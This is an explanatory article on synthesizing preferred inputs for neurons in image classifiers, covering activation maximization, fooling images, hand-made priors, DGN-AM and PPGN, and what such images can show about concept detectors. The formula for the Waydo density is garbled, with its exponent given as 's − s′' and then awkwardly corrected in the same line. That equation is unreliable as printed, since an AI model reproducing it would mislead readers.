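# Preferred inputs and the reading of single neurons as concept detectors

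## Background: neurons, preferred stimuli and two kinds of code

A preferred input of a neuron in an artificial neural network is an input that makes the neuron strongly active. Between 2014 and 2019, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski, Jeff Clune and colleagues developed methods that synthesize preferred images for neurons in networks that classify photographs, and used these images to study what a network had learned, neuron by neuron. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy et al., 2016) describes the aim as studying what each neuron "has learned to detect". This wording treats a neuron as a concept detector, meaning that the neuron is active when some nameable thing, such as a candle or a face, is present in the input, is inactive otherwise, and is used by the network to process that thing. Neuroscientists have argued since the 1960s over how much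 of this a strong response from a single cell can establish, and the same argument now applies to artificial networks.

### An image classifier: CaffeNet

An artificial neural network consists of many simple computing elements called neurons or units. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and, in most layers, replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is its activation. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs match the labels people have given to a large set of examples.

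Most of the early experiments on preferred inputs used CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet, the 2012 network often credited with starting the modern era of neural-network research. CaffeNet was trained on the 2012 edition of ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes the network's layers, which begin with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. A convolutional layer applies small filters, each a grid of weights, at regular positions across its input. conv1 has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels, which move across the image four pixels at a time, and conv5 has 256 filters. A filter performs the same computation everywhere, so researchers usually count it as one neuron even though it produces a value at every position. After conv1, conv2 and conv5, a pooling step keeps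 only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes the exact position of a pattern matter less.

Two fully connected layers follow, fc6 and fc7, with 4,096 neurons each. Every neuron there receives the output of the whole layer below and can combine information from all parts of the image. The output layer, fc8, has 1,000 neurons, one for each ImageNet class. A function called softmax turns their activations a₁ … a₁₀₀₀ into probabilities:

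pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

The class with the highest probability is the network's answer. Training ties each fc8 neuron to one class, because it raises the activation of the "tiger shark" neuron on photographs labeled "tiger shark" and lowers it on the rest. Training does not tie neurons in the hidden layers, conv1 through fc7, to anything in particular. They take on whatever role helps the output layer, so researchers have to investigate to find out what that role is.

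Results on CaffeNet are about an eight-layer design from 2012, which was no longer the newest by 2016. Nguyen and colleagues also tried their method on two deeper networks they called state-of-the-art, the 22-layer GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet.

### The model from neuroscience

The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the method back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. In the 1950s they recorded from single cells in a cat's primary visual cortex while showing the cat different images on a screen. One cell fired strongly for a bar of light, but only in certain positions and orientations. Neuroscientists call such a cell an edge detector and call the images that make it fire its preferred stimuli. The method is to find the stimulus that excites a cell most and then name the cell after it.

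CaffeNet resembles the visual cortex in structure. Gale and colleagues compare a convolutional filter to the cortex's "simple cells", each of which responds to a line of one orientation at one place, with similar cells covering other places. They compare pooling to "complex cells", each of which responds to the most active simple cell nearby. In both systems, later stages respond to more complicated patterns than earlier ones. If edges come first and shapes later, one might expect the last stages to contain cells for whole objects, or for individual people.

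The usual name for such a cell, "grandmother cell", began as a joke. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, recounts that in 1969 the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told an MIT class about a fictional surgeon who removes all the cells that encode a patient's mother from the patient's brain, and then studies "grandmother cells". At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed that the brain contains "gnostic units" for complex objects. Barwich points out that researchers never settled whether a grandmother cell was supposed to respond to one person's own grandmother or to grandmothers in general, or whether it would respond to sight alone or also to a voice or a smell.

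In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) reported evidence of what looked like a grandmother cell. They worked with eight epilepsy patients in whom surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and matters for memory. In a morning session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers selected the pictures that had triggered a response, and later that day they showed the patient three to eight different views of each pictured subject. They counted a response only if it exceeded the cell's resting activity by five standard deviations and contained at least two spikes (the electrical pulses a cell uses to signal).

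Of 993 recorded units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these responded to different views of the same person, building, animal or object. A unit here is either one cell or a few neighbouring cells that the electrode could not separate. One cell in the right hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her printed name, but not to other women dressed as Catwoman. A face and a string of letters share no visual features, so the researchers concluded that the cell's activity was compatible with an abstract representation of the person.

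Nguyen and colleagues begin their 2016 paper with this cell. They take from it the idea that an image that strongly excites a neuron can reveal an abstract concept. They also take from it that one neuron can respond to several visually different kinds of input, which complicates the idea. They call such a neuron multifaceted.

### Why one celebrity among ninety pictures is weak evidence

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that the cell responded only to Halle Berry, and they gave three reasons for caution. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. The patients saw only a tiny fraction of the things they could recognize. The experimenters also found an effective picture within about half an hour, which would be very unlikely if each cell had only one trigger. If that trigger were one of 10,000 familiar things, a set of 94 pictures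 would include it less than one time in a hundred. Using famous faces improves those odds, but hardly enough to explain 132 responsive units.

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. Let a be the fraction of all known items to which a cell responds, and treat every value of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the experiment. If the cell then responds to s out of S stimuli, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

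f(a) = (S + 1) · C(S, s) · aˢ · (1 − a)ˢ⁻ˢ′, with s′ = s and the last exponent equal to S − s,

 where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s stimuli out of S. For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, the density peaks at a = 1%. An adult can recognize between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, by an estimate that Waydo and colleagues cite, and one per cent of those is 100 to 300.

From 1,425 units in 34 sessions, Waydo and colleagues estimated an average a of 0.54%, or 50 to 150 items per cell. At that rate, a cell tested with 88 unrelated pictures has a 62% chance of responding to none, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one and an 8% chance of responding to more. Most cells that respond will therefore appear to respond to only one thing. The model is crude. It predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, but the recordings contained about 8, and it assumes that every cell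 takes part in representing objects. Waydo and colleagues allow that the cells might instead signal familiarity, in which case each might respond to only one or a few of the items that the memory system is currently tracking, but the warning about small samples still applies.

Later recordings fit the cautious reading. Barwich reports that cells responsive to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. The cells' discoverers titled a later paper *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008). In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) show a cell that fired to photographs of the actor Mr. T and to his written name. It also fired to Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. Arruda and Quian Quiroga take this as a sign of a learned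 association between Mr. T and Lundgren. They describe each concept as represented by a small group of cells that overlaps with the groups for related concepts.

Researchers still dispute whether the word "concept" fits these cells. A recent study proposed that some of them respond to faces that look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study showed each picture only once and set a low threshold for a response, two standard deviations, so many of the responses could be false positives. They add that the responses came too late to be part of visual perception, at 438 milliseconds for cells that responded to a single identity. These objections are serious, but Arruda and Quian Quiroga are themselves a party to the dispute.

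### Local and distributed codes

A choice between two kinds of code underlies the debate over grandmother cells. In a local code, one neuron stands for one concept. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity over several neurons stands for a concept, and each neuron contributes to the patterns for several concepts. Suppose that every image shows exactly one of four things and that a neuron is either active (1) or inactive (0).

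| Image shows | Local code: neurons A, B, C, D | Distributed code: neurons P, Q |
|---|---|---|
| Teapot | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Lighthouse | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Lion | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| School bus | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both codes identify the four things without error. In the local code, a picture that activates A shows a teapot, and "A detects teapots" is true. In the distributed code, a search for a picture that activates P might also end with a teapot, but "P detects teapots" is false because P is just as active for a lion. Teapots can still be identified in the distributed code by subtracting the activation of Q from that of P, which gives 1 for a teapot and 0 or less for the other three things. A weighted combination of this kind is a direction in the space of activations, and a single neuron is the special case in which only one weight differs from zero.

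A distributed code needs fewer neurons than a local one. Ten on-off neurons can represent ten concepts in a local code and 1,024 in a distributed one. Networks with graded activations can also store more features than they have neurons by a different method, called superposition. But a distributed code can be ambiguous when two concepts appear together. A teapot and a lighthouse together activate both P and Q, which is also the pattern for a lion. Gale and colleagues recount that Jeffrey Bowers and co-workers found units perfectly selective for single letters or words in networks that had to hold several words in memory at once, but none in networks that handled words one at a time. A network's task may therefore affect which code it learns.

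Codes can also fall between local and fully distributed. Waydo and colleagues describe this range by a, the fraction of all U items to which a cell responds. At one extreme, a grandmother cell responds to a single item (a = 1/U), and at the other, a cell in a fully distributed code responds to half of them (a = 1/2). The two codes in the table are at these extremes, with a = 1/4 and a = 1/2. The human cells, at about 0.5%, are far towards the local end, but each still responds to many items. The output layer of CaffeNet is local by design. Whether its hidden layers are also local was an open question, as studies of such networks have reported grandmother cells, object detectors that fall short of grandmother cells, and distributed codes.

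### From an image to a concept detector

Activation maximization synthesizes a neuron's preferred input by repeatedly making small changes that raise the neuron's activation. If the resulting image shows a teapot, concluding that the neuron is a teapot detector requires five claims, each of which can be false even if the other four are true.

1. **The image's content comes from the neuron and not from the image prior**, the constraint that keeps synthesized images close to natural ones. This fails if the neuron responds to the teapot alone and the prior adds a table and a tablecloth that do nothing for the activation.
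2. **The image represents everything that drives the neuron strongly.** This fails if the neuron responds as strongly to the printed word "teapot", as the Halle Berry cell did to a name, and the image shows only the object.
3. **Inputs without the concept do not drive the neuron.** This fails if teapots produce the highest activations but jugs and kettles produce moderate ones, so that any threshold low enough to catch most teapots also lets in a crowd of other vessels.
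4. **The neuron, and not some combination of neurons, is the unit that carries the concept.** This fails if the neuron is active only for teapots but misses many of them, while a weighted sum of its activation and those of twenty others picks out nearly all.
5. **The network relies on the neuron for that concept.** This fails if the neuron tracks teapots perfectly but later layers give its output almost no weight, so that the network classifies teapots just as well without it.

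Researchers recording from a patient's brain can test the second and third claims only as far as a half-hour session allows, and the recording by itself cannot test the fifth. An artificial network is far easier to examine because researchers can run every training image through it, record every neuron's response, and switch a neuron off to see what changes.

The output neurons of CaffeNet are a poor test of the whole inference. The network's answer "candle" is a high activation of the candle neuron relative to the other 999 output neurons, so the fourth and fifth claims hold there by construction. The images that open the 2016 paper, which make the strongest impression, all belong to output neurons. A recognizable candle in that layer is evidence about the synthesis method, but it doesn't show whether any of the 8,192 neurons in fc6 and fc7 represents a concept of its own.

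## How a preferred input is synthesized

Researchers can find preferred inputs by searching a large collection of photographs for the ones that activate a neuron most, usually the top nine. Nguyen and colleagues (2016) gave reasons for building the image from scratch instead. A search requires photographs similar to those the network learned from, and someone probing a downloaded network may not know what those were. Even the right collection is a tiny sample of all possible images and may not include the most informative one. A photograph also contains many things, so if a picture of a lawn mower on grass activates a neuron strongly, it is unclear from the picture alone whether the mower or the grass is responsible. If an image synthesized for that neuron contains grass, the grass is more likely to matter.

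Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, describe a neuron in layer conv5 of a close relative of AlexNet that responded most strongly to dog faces. The nine photographs that activated it most were misleading because none contained flowers, yet the neuron also responded to flowers on a blanket in front of a webcam. The images synthesized for it partly showed this response to flowers.

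Searching has the advantage of finding only real images. A synthesized image can look like anything, and most of the work on synthesis has gone into making the results recognizable. The lawn-mower argument holds only if the techniques that make an image recognizable do not themselves add grass to it.

### Climbing the activation

Let x be an image and a(x) the activation it causes in the chosen neuron. Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and co-workers posed the problem of activation maximization in 2009 as finding

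x* = argmax a(x),

the image for which a(x) is largest. An image for CaffeNet has 227 × 227 pixels with three colour values each, or 154,587 numbers in all. The gradient ∂a/∂x lists, for each of these numbers, how fast the activation would rise if that number increased slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, delivers the whole list in one backward pass through the network. The algorithm starts from random noise and repeats the step

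xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ,

where η is a small step size, until the activation reaches a chosen level or a set number of steps has passed. Training a network holds the images fixed and changes the weights, whereas activation maximization holds the weights fixed and changes the image. Neither procedure guarantees the best possible result. The steps lead uphill to some peak, and a higher one may exist elsewhere.

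For the simplest kind of neuron the answer is exact. Suppose that a neuron only computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, a(x) = w·x, where w is the list of its weights. The gradient is then w for every image. Each step adds a little more of w, and the activation grows without limit as the image gains contrast. A definite answer requires fixing the length of x, written ‖x‖, at some value c. Because

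w·x = ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and x, the activation is largest when the angle is zero. The preferred input is therefore x* = c · w/‖w‖, which is the list of weights itself, scaled. With w = (2, −1, 2) and c = 3, the best input is (2, −1, 2), and it produces an activation of 9. A penalty on length leads to the same picture: w·x − λ‖x‖² has its peak at x = w/(2λ), so λ affects only the contrast.

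Neurons in conv1 come close to this case. A conv1 neuron's preferred input is an 11 × 11 patch that looks like the neuron's filter, typically an edge at some orientation or a blob of colour, so printing the weights would show the same thing. Even here, the preferred input doesn't show how the neuron responds to other inputs. The input (3, 0, 0) looks quite different from (2, −1, 2) but still produces an activation of 6, two-thirds of the maximum.

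Deeper neurons are not linear, because the neurons below them switch on and off as the image changes. No formula gives their preferred input, and displaying their weights shows little, since those weights apply to other neurons, not pixels. But over a short enough distance, a deep neuron behaves almost like a linear one with the gradient in place of w, so the algorithm can increase the neuron's activation by changing the image in small steps along the gradient.

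### Why plain ascent gives unrecognizable images

Without further constraints, the climb usually ends at something that looks like coloured static. This is possible because an image has so many pixels that tiny changes, all raising the activation, can together raise it more than anything a viewer would recognize. Suppose a linear neuron has 154,587 weights, each either +0.01 or −0.01, in no visible pattern. Raising each colour value by one unit on the usual scale of 0 to 255 where the weight is positive, and lowering it by one where the weight is negative, makes no visible difference to the image but raises the activation by 154,587 × 0.01, or about 1,546. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the activation by about 4. Yosinski and colleagues cite work by Ian Goodfellow and co-workers that attributes the abundance of unnatural, strongly activating images to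 real networks being almost linear over short distances.

Yosinski and colleagues also tentatively explain why the static is so fine-grained. In natural images, coarse patterns carry more energy than fine ones. Across the ImageNet validation photographs, the five conv1 edge filters for the coarsest patterns had a mean activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. A conv2 neuron that combines both kinds of signal would need larger weights on the fine filters for them to have any influence. Backpropagation multiplies by those same weights on the way down to the pixels, so the gradient would favour fine detail.

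Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, measured how much confidence, meaning the softmax probability of a class, such images can get from a network. They used two trained networks, LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the version of AlexNet distributed with the Caffe software. Most of the experiments used an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm kept the best image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these images at random, altered it slightly, and used the altered image to replace the best image for any class in which the network gave it higher confidence.

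The algorithm stored images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel value mutated independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network took the position of a pixel and returned its colour. This network contained functions such as sine waves, which produce repetition and symmetry in the images. People using a website called Picbreeder had already bred recognizable pictures with the indirect encoding by picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet often classified those pictures sensibly. The encoding could therefore have produced images that both people and networks recognize, which is what Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for.

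| Images | Median confidence |
|---|---|
| MNIST digits, either encoding, 200 generations | 99.99% |
| ImageNet classes, direct encoding, 20,000 generations | 21.59% |
| ImageNet classes, indirect encoding, 5,000 generations | 88.11% |
| All 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs | 60.3% |
| Validation photographs that AlexNet classified correctly | 86.7% |

The evolved images were mostly unrecognizable, but AlexNet assigned those made with the indirect encoding about as much confidence as photographs it classified correctly. The direct encoding did much worse on ImageNet, though it still reached at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. Gradient ascent on the pixels did better than either, reaching 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognizable images. Nguyen and colleagues called all of these fooling images.

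Many of the regular images made some sense to a viewer who knew the class. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. Some images repeated one element many times, and removing the extra copies often lowered the classifier's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues explained these results by what a classifier is trained to do. It learns p(y|x), the probability of a class y given an image x, which requires only features that separate one class from the other 999. It does not learn p(x), how likely x is to occur as an image. The region of image space it assigns to "starfish" can therefore be far larger than the region that pictures of starfish occupy, and an optimizer can find images in the rest of it.

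Some fooling images worked on more than one network. When Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of the ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting weights, about 64% of the images evolved for one copy received the same label from the other. The figure was about 20% between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Adding fooling images to the training set as a separate class cut the ImageNet network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images to the new class, apparently because it had learned to detect their style. The digit network was still easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining.

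The optimization has succeeded when it produces a fooling image, because the image does strongly activate the neuron. Fooling images are therefore evidence against the claim that a neuron stays inactive when the input lacks its concept. But they are of little use for naming the neuron, so researchers who wanted names began to restrict the images the optimizer could produce.

### Hand-made image priors

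An image prior enters the objective as a penalty R(x), which is large for images that look unnatural:

x* = argmax (a(x) − R(x)).

Yosinski and colleagues found it more convenient to apply the prior as an operation r, which turns an image into a slightly more natural version of itself after each gradient step:

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x).

This form is also more general, since some useful operations are not the gradient of any penalty. They tested four operations, each meant to reduce a particular defect. Pixel values are measured relative to the average ImageNet image, so a pixel with value zero matches the average.

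**Decay** multiplies the whole image by 1 − θ, where θ is small. This stops a few pixels with extreme values from dominating. Karen Simonyan and co-workers had used it before. **Gaussian blur** averages each pixel with its neighbours, which removes fine-grained static. Blurring takes more computation than the other operations, so the program does it only every few steps.

Decay and blur leave weak, smooth patterns all over the image, because almost every pixel can contribute a little to the activation and so the gradient changes them all. Two clipping operations remove this background. **Clipping by norm** sets the weakest pixels to zero, judged by how far each is from zero across its three colours. **Clipping by contribution** does the same to the pixels that contribute least to the neuron's activation, whether they are strong or weak. Measuring contributions directly would require setting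 each of the 51,529 pixels to zero in turn and running the network again each time. Yosinski and colleagues instead multiplied each pixel value by its gradient, added the results for the three colours and took the absolute value. This gives the exact size of the effect for a linear neuron and an approximation for a deep one.

Each operation helped somewhat on its own, and combinations worked better. The optimization failed altogether with too much decay. Yosinski and colleagues generated images with 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the results and kept four that complemented each other.

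| Decay θ | Blur width | Steps between blurs | Pixels clipped by norm | Pixels clipped by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.3 | none | – | 20% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 90% |

For the "gorilla" output neuron, the first row gave a few isolated regions, the second fine-grained patterns and the third soft, coarse ones. Yosinski and colleagues judged the third row the best single setting but advised looking at all four. The same neuron has four different preferred images, one for each prior, and nothing in the neuron determines which is right. People picked the settings because the images looked recognizable, so their recognizability can't count as a discovery about the network. There is also a trade-off between naturalness and activation. In the 2014 experiments, adding decay lowered the average confidence from 99.99% to 98.59%, and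 with stronger blurring many classes never reached 99%, although some of the pictures were clearer.

Other groups added more priors of this kind. Some penalized total variation, a measure of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Some shifted or rotated the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes could build up. Others started from an average of real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues conclude in their 2019 survey that most of these methods match only the local statistics of natural images. An image for the "bell pepper" neuron might show several scattered pieces of shiny green pepper but no whole pepper.

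The scattered pieces have two possible explanations. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin, which is enough to tell peppers from the other classes. Or it may have learned the whole shape, but the optimizer may be unable to assemble it by adjusting pixels one at a time when another patch of skin raises the activation just as well. Yosinski and colleagues favored the second explanation. Even with their simple priors, images of beetles showed structure spanning more than 100 pixels, and they suggested that earlier priors had been too weak to reveal what the network had learned. Testing this explanation required a stronger prior.

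### DGN-AM: searching the code of an image generator

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues introduced deep generator network activation maximization (DGN-AM). Their algorithm adjusts the input of a second network, an image generator that produces the picture, instead of adjusting pixels directly.

Two of the paper's authors, Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox, had already trained the generator. They took CaffeNet up to layer fc6 as a fixed encoder E, which turns an image x into a code of 4,096 numbers, y = E(x). They then trained the generator G to reverse this, so that G(E(x)) comes out close to x. fc6 discards much of an image's detail, so many images fit one code and the generator has to fill in the rest. Three training objectives determine how it does so:

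- the generated image should match the original pixel by pixel;
- the two images should produce similar activations in a convolutional part of CaffeNet;
- a fourth network, the discriminator, which learns at the same time to tell generated images from real ones, should fail to do so.

Training the generator against a discriminator comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) reported in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* that the images are blurrier without this training.

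Once G is trained, nobody changes its weights again. To visualize a neuron h in a target network Φ, which may be CaffeNet or some other network, DGN-AM looks for the code

ŷ = argmax (Φₕ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖), with λ = 0.005.

Φₕ(G(y)) is the activation of neuron h when the target network receives the image that G draws from y. The search repeats the following steps, starting from a random code:

1. The generator turns the code y into an image G(y).
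2. The target network processes the image, which gives the activation of neuron h.
3. Backpropagation computes how the activation depends on each pixel, then carries on through the generator to find how it depends on each of the 4,096 code values. By the chain rule, ∂Φₕ/∂y = ∂Φₕ/∂G(y) · ∂G(y)/∂y.
4. The algorithm moves the code a small step in the direction that raises the activation, less the small penalty on the code's length.
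5. It clips every code value to the range from 0 to 3σ.

The upper limit in the last step is 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of each fc6 neuron's activation. Nguyen and colleagues measured σ for all 4,096 neurons on real photographs from the validation set. The lower limit is zero because fc6 neurons never output a negative number. Code values far above 3σ were very rare in the generator's training, so there is no reason to expect a sensible picture from them. The researchers found that this crude limit improved the images substantially.

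Searching over codes works better than searching over pixels because each code value changes many pixels in a coordinated way, for example by making an object larger. The optimizer has only 4,096 numbers to adjust instead of 154,587. When it works on pixels directly, it can add a patch of pepper skin anywhere.

The linear neuron from earlier shows how a generator can leave out part of what a neuron responds to. Suppose that the generator is also linear, G(y) = My for some matrix M, and that the length of the code y is fixed. The activation is w·(My) = (Mᵀw)·y, so the best code points along Mᵀw and the resulting image is proportional to MMᵀw. If the columns of M are perpendicular and of length one, this image is, up to scale, the part of w that the generator can produce. The rest of w is missing from the image, however much it matters to the neuron. A real generator is not linear, but it too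 can only produce images within its range, and separate tests are needed to determine whether the content of such an image comes from the neuron or from the generator.

As in 2015, people chose the settings by eye. Nguyen and colleagues tried random values of the penalty weight, the step size and the number of steps, and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They also report no correlation between how strongly an image activated its neuron and how recognizable it was, so a good-looking image is not evidence of a strong response.

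### Why the code comes from fc6

A generator can learn to reverse any layer, and Nguyen and colleagues compared generators for conv3, conv5, fc6 and fc7. The optimized images typically repeated one fragment many times when the codes came from the two convolutional layers, but showed coherent objects when the codes came from the fully connected layers. The best results came from fc6.

The reverse is true when the code comes from a photograph. Generators rebuild a photograph much better from its conv3 code than from its fc6 code, since the lower layer keeps more of the detail. But the parts of a photograph are already arranged, whereas activation maximization has to build the whole code itself. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the local character of convolutional codes makes this harder. Each number in such a code describes a small patch, so the optimizer has to adjust the patches separately.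 Nothing determines whether the picture should contain one robin or four, and a good fragment raises the activation wherever it appears. An fc6 code depends on the whole image, so it can represent the number, size and position of objects, and the generator produces all the pixels to fit.

They also suggest that convolutional codes may be harder to search because they contain more numbers. The conv5 layer outputs 256 × 13 × 13 = 43,264 numbers, about ten times as many as fc6. They did not run an experiment to separate this explanation from the first, and both could be true. Both attribute the difference to the search rather than the neuron, so the repeated fragments that earlier methods produced are weak evidence that a network has learned only fragments.

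### Plug and Play Generative Networks

DGN-AM tends to give almost the same picture every time. For the "cardoon" neuron (a cardoon is a plant like a thistle), different random starts repeatedly led to a close-up of one plant against a green background, while photographs in the cardoon class vary much more. To fix this, Nguyen and colleagues developed Plug and Play Generative Networks (PPGN), which treat activation maximization as drawing samples from a probability distribution instead of looking for a single peak.

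The distribution they want is p(x|y = c), the distribution of images given that they belong to class c. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to p(x) · p(y = c|x), where p(x) says how plausible x is as an image and p(y = c|x) is the classifier's confidence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a standard sampling method then says to follow the gradient of the sum and add some random noise at each step:

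xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · ∂log p(y = c|xₜ)/∂xₜ + β · ∂log p(xₜ)/∂xₜ + noise.

The first added term moves the image towards higher activation of the chosen neuron relative to the other neurons in its layer. The second moves it towards realistic images, whatever they show. The noise makes the process visit different images. The step sizes α and β set the balance between the two terms, and the size of the noise is set separately.

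The older methods are special cases. Setting β and the noise to zero leaves only the first term, which produces a fooling image. Decay corresponds to assuming that p(x) is a normal distribution centred on the average image. The gradient of log p(x) is then proportional to −x, so each step shrinks x by a constant fraction. DGN-AM applies the same assumption to the code, adds no noise, and otherwise relies on the generator.

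No one can write down p(x) for photographs, but the update needs only the gradient of its logarithm, and a network called a denoising autoencoder can approximate that. Such a network receives data to which someone has added random noise of variance σ², and it learns to return the clean version. If R(x) is its output, then

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ².

Suppose, as a one-dimensional example, that the clean data are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². If adding noise with variance σ² to a clean number gives x, the best estimate of the clean number is x · s²/(s² + σ²). Subtracting x and dividing by σ² gives −x/(s² + σ²), which approaches −x/s², the exact gradient of the log probability, as the noise shrinks. Removing noise therefore means moving towards values that are more common in the data, and the size of the move measures how steeply the log probability rises.

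Nguyen and colleagues first trained a denoiser on pixels. It modeled images poorly, and the sampling process moved slowly from one image to another. They then trained one on fc6 codes and ran the update on the code h of a DGN-AM generator:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + α · ∂log p(y = c|G(hₜ))/∂hₜ + β · (R(hₜ) − hₜ) + noise.

These images still looked much like those of DGN-AM. The version that worked best used the existing networks instead of a separate denoiser. The generator turns a code into an image, the encoder turns that image back into a code, and the difference between the new code and the old one serves as the realism term. If a code is unrealistic, the generator tends to produce a realistic image anyway, and the encoder then returns a more realistic code.

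The settings for this version were α = 1, β = 10⁻⁵ and noise of size 10⁻¹⁷. The noise is meant to produce variety, but at that size it has almost no effect, and larger amounts often made the images worse. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the learned prior on the code is the only difference from their DGN-AM runs, so the extra variety must come from the prior. β had to stay small because a large value pulled the images away from the class and towards generic ones.

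The cardoon images became much more varied and resembled a random selection of cardoon photographs, whereas DGN-AM's close-ups resembled the nine photographs that activate the neuron most. The close-ups are therefore better for finding out what activates the neuron most strongly. PPGN's images focus less on this but show a wider range of what the neuron responds to, and that range depends partly on the model of p(x). A learned prior does not rule out fooling images. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions and searched for images to match a given sentence, some of the results scored highly but were unrecognizable.

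Diffusion models, which overtook GANs as image generators after 2016, also learn to remove noise. They do this at many noise strengths, and so estimate the same gradient of log p(x). Adding a neuron's gradient to each denoising step gives an update of the same form as PPGN's, but with a much better model of what images look like.

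## Does the image show the neuron or the generator?

One objection to DGN-AM is that its generator will draw a plausible object for any neuron, even one that responds only to a patch of green, so viewers will take every neuron for an object detector. Nguyen and colleagues conceded in their 2019 survey that a powerful prior raises the risk of misleading images, since a visible feature may come from the prior, the network under study or both. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) still list this ambiguity as a key drawback of generators.

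A two-pixel example shows how a neuron's preferred image can include something the neuron ignores. Suppose the first pixel is bright when a candle is present and the second when a table is present. The generator has a single code value y and always draws the two together, so G(y) = (y, y). A neuron with weights (1, 0) responds to the candle and ignores the table. Raising y raises its activation, so its preferred image shows both. A neuron with weights (0, 1), which ignores the candle, gets the same image. Telling the two neurons apart requires a further measurement, such as setting the table pixel to zero, which leaves the first neuron's activation unchanged and reduces the second's to zero. A real generator has thousands of code values and links objects less rigidly, but it may still link those that usually appear together in its training photographs.

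### Neurons trained on altered photographs

Nguyen and colleagues tested for this by giving some neurons an unnatural preference and checking whether the preferred images showed it. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. They used the usual generator, trained on unaltered photographs.

| Alteration | Preferred images of the neurons for altered classes |
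|---|---|
| Each photograph cut into quarters and reassembled in random order | Cut-up objects |
| Colour channels reordered, so that red turns green, green turns blue and blue turns red | Objects in the swapped colours |
| Gaussian blur with a radius of 3 | Objects with washed-out details, often without sharp textures |

In the same networks, the preferred images of neurons for the ordinary classes often showed whole objects with realistic colours and sharp textures. Both groups of neurons shared a network, a generator and a synthesis method, so the difference must come from the neurons, and the generator does not draw a well-formed object for every neuron. However, the evidence is a set of example images that people judged by eye.

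In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues had suggested that classifiers often ignore an object's overall structure and learn only local features such as colour and texture. The coherent images from DGN-AM seemed to refute this, and they cited the experiment as evidence that the structure did not come from the prior. But the experiment's 2,000-class network had to tell an intact lamp from a cut-up one, so its training rewarded neurons for responding to the arrangement of the parts. Ordinary CaffeNet doesn't have to make that distinction, so it might recognize a lamp from the texture of the shade, and the generator might then supply the stand. The experiment shows that the images can convey global structure when a neuron depends on it, but it doesn't establish whether the generator adds structure that a neuron ignores. A better test would use a network that can detect only small patches, because any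 whole objects in its preferred images would have to come from the generator.

Comparing the two halves of a network also cannot reveal anything that the generator adds to every image. Suppose a linear generator adds a fixed background b, so that G(y) = My + b. The preferred images of two neurons with weights w₁ and w₂ are then b plus a multiple of MMᵀw₁ and b plus a multiple of MMᵀw₂. The images differ because the weights do, but b appears in both, even if neither neuron responds to it.

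Several smaller checks also suggest that the images contain information about the network. Nguyen and colleagues found that, for pairs of similar classes, the synthesized images differed in the same ways as the photographs that activated each neuron most. The bullfrog often had darker, rougher skin than the tree frog, and the impala had longer horns than the hartebeest. Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable in both sets. To test whether the generator was copying its training data, they searched for the nearest training photograph in the same class, comparing pixels and activations in each of CaffeNet's eight layers. They found no evidence of memorization.

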